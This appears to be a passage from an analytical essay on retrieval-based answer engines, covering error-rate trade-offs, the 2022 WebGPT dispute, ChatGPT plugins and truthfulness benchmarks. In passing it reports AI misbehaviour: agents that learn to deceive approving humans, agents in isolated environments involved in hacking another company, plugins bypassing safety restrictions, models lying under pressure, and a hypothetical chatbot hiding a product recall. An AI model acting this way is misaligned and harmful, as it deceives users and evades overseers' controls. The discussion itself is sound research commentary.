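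As more tasks qualify, use grows. Suppose it grows tenfold.

| | Error rate | Total answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 1 million | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| After | 5% | 10 million | 9.5 million | 500,000 |

The system is four times as reliable, and it produces two and a half times as many wrong answers.

Whether people are worse off depends on where they would otherwise have taken the extra nine million questions. A source that is wrong 10% of the time would have given them 900,000 wrong answers, while the system gives only 300,000 more than before, so the change prevents errors overall. If they would have asked an expert who is wrong 1% of the time, they would have got only 90,000 wrong answers, and the change adds errors. The break-even error rate is about 3.3%, which is 300,000 divided by nine million. If nobody would have asked these questions elsewhere, the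 change adds 300,000 wrong answers and 8.7 million right ones.

Few of the audits of answer engines compared them with ordinary search, so there is little data on this part of the calculation. In the British trials, people learned about as much on political issues from a chatbot as from their own searches, which suggests that replacing search with a chatbot made little difference there.

Counting errors also understates the harm, because the newly automated tasks are the ones in which errors cost more. In the model, whoever decides to automate a task also pays for the mistakes. Suppose instead that an error costs $60, of which the firm pays $15 and its customers pay the rest. At a 5% error rate, errors cost the firm an average of 75 cents per answer. Automation saves it $1 per answer, so it goes ahead. But the full cost of errors is $3 per answer, so the firm and its customers together lose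 $2. Rulings like the one against Air Canada shift some of the customers' cost back to the company.

The model applies best where retrieval makes an existing task more reliable, but in many company systems the task would be impossible without retrieval.

### The 2022 dispute about WebGPT

In August 2022, Hilton, then at OpenAI, posted a list of what he considered misconceptions about the company on an online AI alignment forum. He estimated that OpenAI had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum, thought that about ten people were doing safety work. Much of the difference came from how the two classified projects such as WebGPT, which Habryka regarded as capabilities research and as one of the most harmful things OpenAI had done.

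Habryka objected to WebGPT because he expected its main effect would be to make more people build similar systems, though he didn't think GPT-3 with a browser was itself dangerous. He described the work as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet". He thought such systems could make AI much more profitable, which would lead to dangerous models sooner. He also thought these systems would be harder to align, because a model that can take many different actions online and is rewarded when people approve of the results has more opportunities to learn to deceive them.

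Hilton answered that he had led the project and had aimed to explore truthfulness and ways to supervise models on questions their supervisors can't easily judge. Habryka later admitted he was somewhat surprised that people he knew to care about safety had played such a large part in WebGPT. The exchange settled most of the disagreement about intent but didn't resolve the disagreement about effects.

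Paul Christiano, who wasn't a neutral party because he had worked at OpenAI and helped suggest the WebGPT project, argued that its direct contribution to AI acceleration was small. He attributed nearly all the acceleration to larger models and to products that earn money and attract investment. He also disagreed about the source of the danger, which he thought lay in models becoming smart enough to pursue goals in ways that people don't understand. He argued that a model capable of doing serious damage with internet access could very probably do it without, and that if developers relied on keeping such a model offline, a single leak could lead to catastrophe.

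Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's work. Christiano suggested that it was below 0.1%. Habryka replied that the project had taken up 4% to 5% of the research staff, and that 1% would be a more sensible starting point even for someone who didn't think it particularly risky. Christiano's estimate covered only direct risk. He accepted that including indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI succeed or raise money, would move it towards the project's share of the company's activities. This is a large concession on the question of spillover, because spillover is an indirect effect.

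Another participant pointed out that Facebook had published a chatbot that used a search engine before WebGPT came out, so OpenAI was not the first. Habryka hadn't known this, but he thought WebGPT posed a different kind of risk because it could also click on links and decide what to do next. He was right about the difference in design, and later search agents look more like WebGPT. Still, the Facebook paper shows that another large company was connecting language models to live search for its own reasons.

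### How the arguments look now

Habryka's forecast of where research would go has held up well, since deep research and Search-R1 are both search agents trained with reinforcement learning. But an accurate forecast is weak evidence that WebGPT caused research to go that way, and Search-R1 did not need the paid demonstrations and comparisons used to train WebGPT.

The evidence on retrieval's commercial effect is less clear. ChatGPT launched without search and was still a huge success, which supports Christiano's view that browsing did not drive investment at first. Companies have since built a large business on retrieval.

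*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, running in separate closed-off environments, were involved in hacking another company. Habryka could cite this as the kind of harm he feared from agents that act on networks, and Christiano could cite it as a reason not to rely on isolation. The incident doesn't show that WebGPT caused any harm, because five years of other work on agents came in between.

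In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton didn't expect anyone outside the alignment community to take up the problem of negligent falsehoods in the near future. These are falsehoods a model should have known to avoid. By late 2025, almost four years later, the commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis was measuring something close to this by penalizing models that guess instead of declining to answer. That may be too late to count as the near future, but a market for this kind of truthfulness did appear.

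He also expected his approach to be most useful if transformative AI was about 10 to 40 years away and arrived gradually. He saw the work as practice for a later problem, and practice is less useful if the problem arrives early. Any acceleration the work caused would reduce that benefit.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT's browser

The best documented link between this research and a mass-market product is OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023), which announced add-on tools for ChatGPT. OpenAI hosted a web browser itself and published code for searching a firm's own documents. Companies such as Expedia and Instacart supplied other tools.

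The announcement names WebGPT as a motivation for the browser, along with DeepMind's GopherCite, Facebook's BlenderBot 2 and Google's LaMDA 2. It says that letting models read the internet "strictly expands the amount of content they can discuss". Hilton and his WebGPT co-author John Schulman are listed as contributors.

OpenAI's example was a question about the latest Oscars. According to the post, ChatGPT without the browser would have politely replied that its training data didn't include enough information. With the browser, it looked up the winners and used them in a poem. The browser therefore replaced an honest refusal with an answer rather than correcting a false statement. In the table of Tarnbrook's chatbots, this question would move from "declined" to "right", the part of the gain that makes a product more useful but no more truthful.

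Accuracy was also among OpenAI's reasons. The post lists hallucinations first among the problems plugins might help with, followed by recent events and private information. In it, OpenAI argues that references let users check an answer, and that research by language models has "exciting prospects for scalable alignment", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The post also mentions new uses such as ordering food, and cites a working paper's finding that models with tools will probably have much greater economic effects than models without them.

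OpenAI acknowledged that a wider range of uses also widens the range of possible harm. Its testers found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. The browser, much like WebGPT's, could fetch pages but not submit forms, while some of the other companies' plugins were meant for actions such as booking flights. In his essay, Hilton had called for careful thought before anyone trained models on tasks that require real-world side effects. Within 14 months of the essay, OpenAI was offering tools that could act alongside its read-only browser, though offering plugins is different from training a model on such tasks.

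This is good evidence that factuality research influenced a product. It is less clear how much the product depended on it.

### Would companies have built it anyway?

Three of the four systems OpenAI named came from other companies, so there would have been examples to copy even without WebGPT. According to the post, users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out, and many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Perplexity and Microsoft had launched answer engines before OpenAI gave ChatGPT a browser.

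The longer history supports the same conclusion. Question-answering researchers had been connecting neural networks to Wikipedia since at least 2017 to get higher scores on tests. Google had an index of the web, a language model and an obvious reason to combine them. By 2023, any developer could connect a search program to a model that followed instructions, without a breakthrough in truthfulness research. Company chatbots with retrieval would probably have arrived within months of when they did even if every researcher who worked on retrieval to reduce fabrication had chosen another subject.

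Those months could matter to someone who, like Habryka, thinks there is little time to prepare. The argument is also easy to abuse, because everyone in a crowded field can point to others doing similar work.

If answer engines would have appeared anyway, that reduces the research's credit for their benefits as much as its blame for their harms. Its distinct contribution is the work that commercial teams would have been slower to do. Hilton proposed WebGPT's use of human feedback as an example. Having contractors judge claims against quoted sources may have been an original contribution to supervision, even if the browser was not.

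However, the project's use of human feedback also had effects beyond the project. Hilton's work on a chat version of WebGPT fed into ChatGPT, which sold extremely well. Human feedback, the part of the project that was hardest to replace, may therefore also have contributed to the most deployment, though other teams at OpenAI were using it for other purposes at the time.

### What truthfulness tests measure

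Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether truthfulness and capability rise together across many models. The title of their paper, *Safetywashing*, is their term for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to combine these into one capability score per model, based on the mix of tests on which the models differed most. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared how it ranked the models with how each safety test ranked them. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. If two rankings of five models differ only in that second and third place are swapped, the correlation is 90%.

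| Safety measure | Correlation for chat models |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Brier score, a combined measure of accuracy and calibration | 95.5% |
| Calibration error alone | 20.1% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −66.8% |

The two calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on one large exam, not with the combined capability score. Sycophancy here means repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, and the minus sign means more capable models did it more.

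TruthfulQA, one of the tests used for WebGPT, therefore ranked models almost as a capability test would. Its correlation with training compute was even higher, at 83.1%. For comparison, the average correlation between any two of the capability tests was 67.5%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because a score that combines 12 tests is less affected by chance than a single test, so its correlations tend to be higher.

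Ren and colleagues concluded that TruthfulQA, despite its name, mostly measures accuracy, and that a developer could advertise a larger model as a more truthful one. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 without search made fewer factual errors than o3 with search, which fits their conclusion.

The finding shows that making models more capable tends to make them score better on truthfulness. The complaint about WebGPT, though, concerned the opposite effect, that work on truthfulness makes models more capable or more profitable. A correlation across finished models can't establish that. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, notes the related limit that *Safetywashing* measured a broad overlap between safety and capability but did not rerun agents under matched conditions. For retrieval, the tests with search on and off come closer to a matched comparison.

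Another response is that a safety test shouldn't judge the model alone. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as on the system. By this standard, GPT-5 might count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 of 2019, because GPT-5 can help design a weapon and GPT-2 can't. Similarly, how safe it is to rely on a chatbot depends on what people ask it and whether they check the answers, as well as on its accuracy.

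### Are factuality and usefulness the same thing?

For a system that answers questions, it can seem pointless to separate accuracy from usefulness. The customer who asks Tarnbrook about her tent wants the current policy, and an answer with the wrong number of days is both false and useless to her. On this view, research on factuality could hardly avoid making models more deployable, because being right is most of the system's job, and it would be a mistake to call the deployment a side effect.

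This argument is weak because buyers and users don't reward only accuracy. Readers trust answers with broken links as much as answers with working ones, and they trust answers less when the product marks doubtful claims. A company can therefore make its product more appealing without making it more truthful.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's accuracy, meaning whether its beliefs are correct, separately from its honesty, meaning whether its statements match those beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models that scored well on truthfulness tests readily lied under pressure.

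Retrieval does not prevent that kind of failure. Suppose the manufacturer has recalled one of Tarnbrook's stoves, and the shop has instructed its chatbot not to discourage sales. A customer asks whether the stove is safe, the retriever finds the recall notice, and the chatbot replies that there are no known problems. Better search would not have stopped the chatbot from misleading her, because the system had already found the right information.

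The two properties overlap heavily for simple questions with known answers, where retrieval has helped most and been easiest to sell. They diverge when the right response is to decline, express doubt or tell customers something the operator would prefer them not to know. Research on those cases is less likely to make models more capable, and companies have less reason to fund it.

### Checkable answers as a public good

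The strongest case for the research is that attaching sources to AI answers has some features of a public good, so that case doesn't depend on each user getting a better answer. One person's use of a public good, such as clean air, leaves no less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

*Truthful AI* (2021) treats truthfulness partly as a matter of public standards. Besides technical methods, it covers the benefits and drawbacks of consistently truthful AI, ways to judge whether a false statement was negligent, and institutions that could govern such judgments. Hilton drew on it in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, where he argued that truthful models could help society function better and that starting early could establish norms that later systems would have to meet. He considered these benefits somewhat speculative.

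Citations are useful even if hardly anyone opens them, because a few people can check them on behalf of everyone else. Because answer engines showed their citations, Liu, Zhang and Liang could measure how often those citations supported the engines' claims, and Oumi could do the same for AI Overviews. Checking a few thousand answers can reveal a fault that affects millions of users, and a regulator or newspaper can then put pressure on the company. When a model answers from memory, an auditor can still find out whether a statement is true, but has no sources to inspect if it is false.

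This benefit is limited because auditors' reports help only if companies respond to them. Companies also choose which sources to show, and the linked pages may not be the ones the model used.

Answer engines also draw on another public good, the open web, and may weaken it by diverting visits from publishers. If independent reviews of sleep trackers disappeared, an auditor could still confirm that every link supports its sentence, but would have no independent test to check the manufacturers' claims against.
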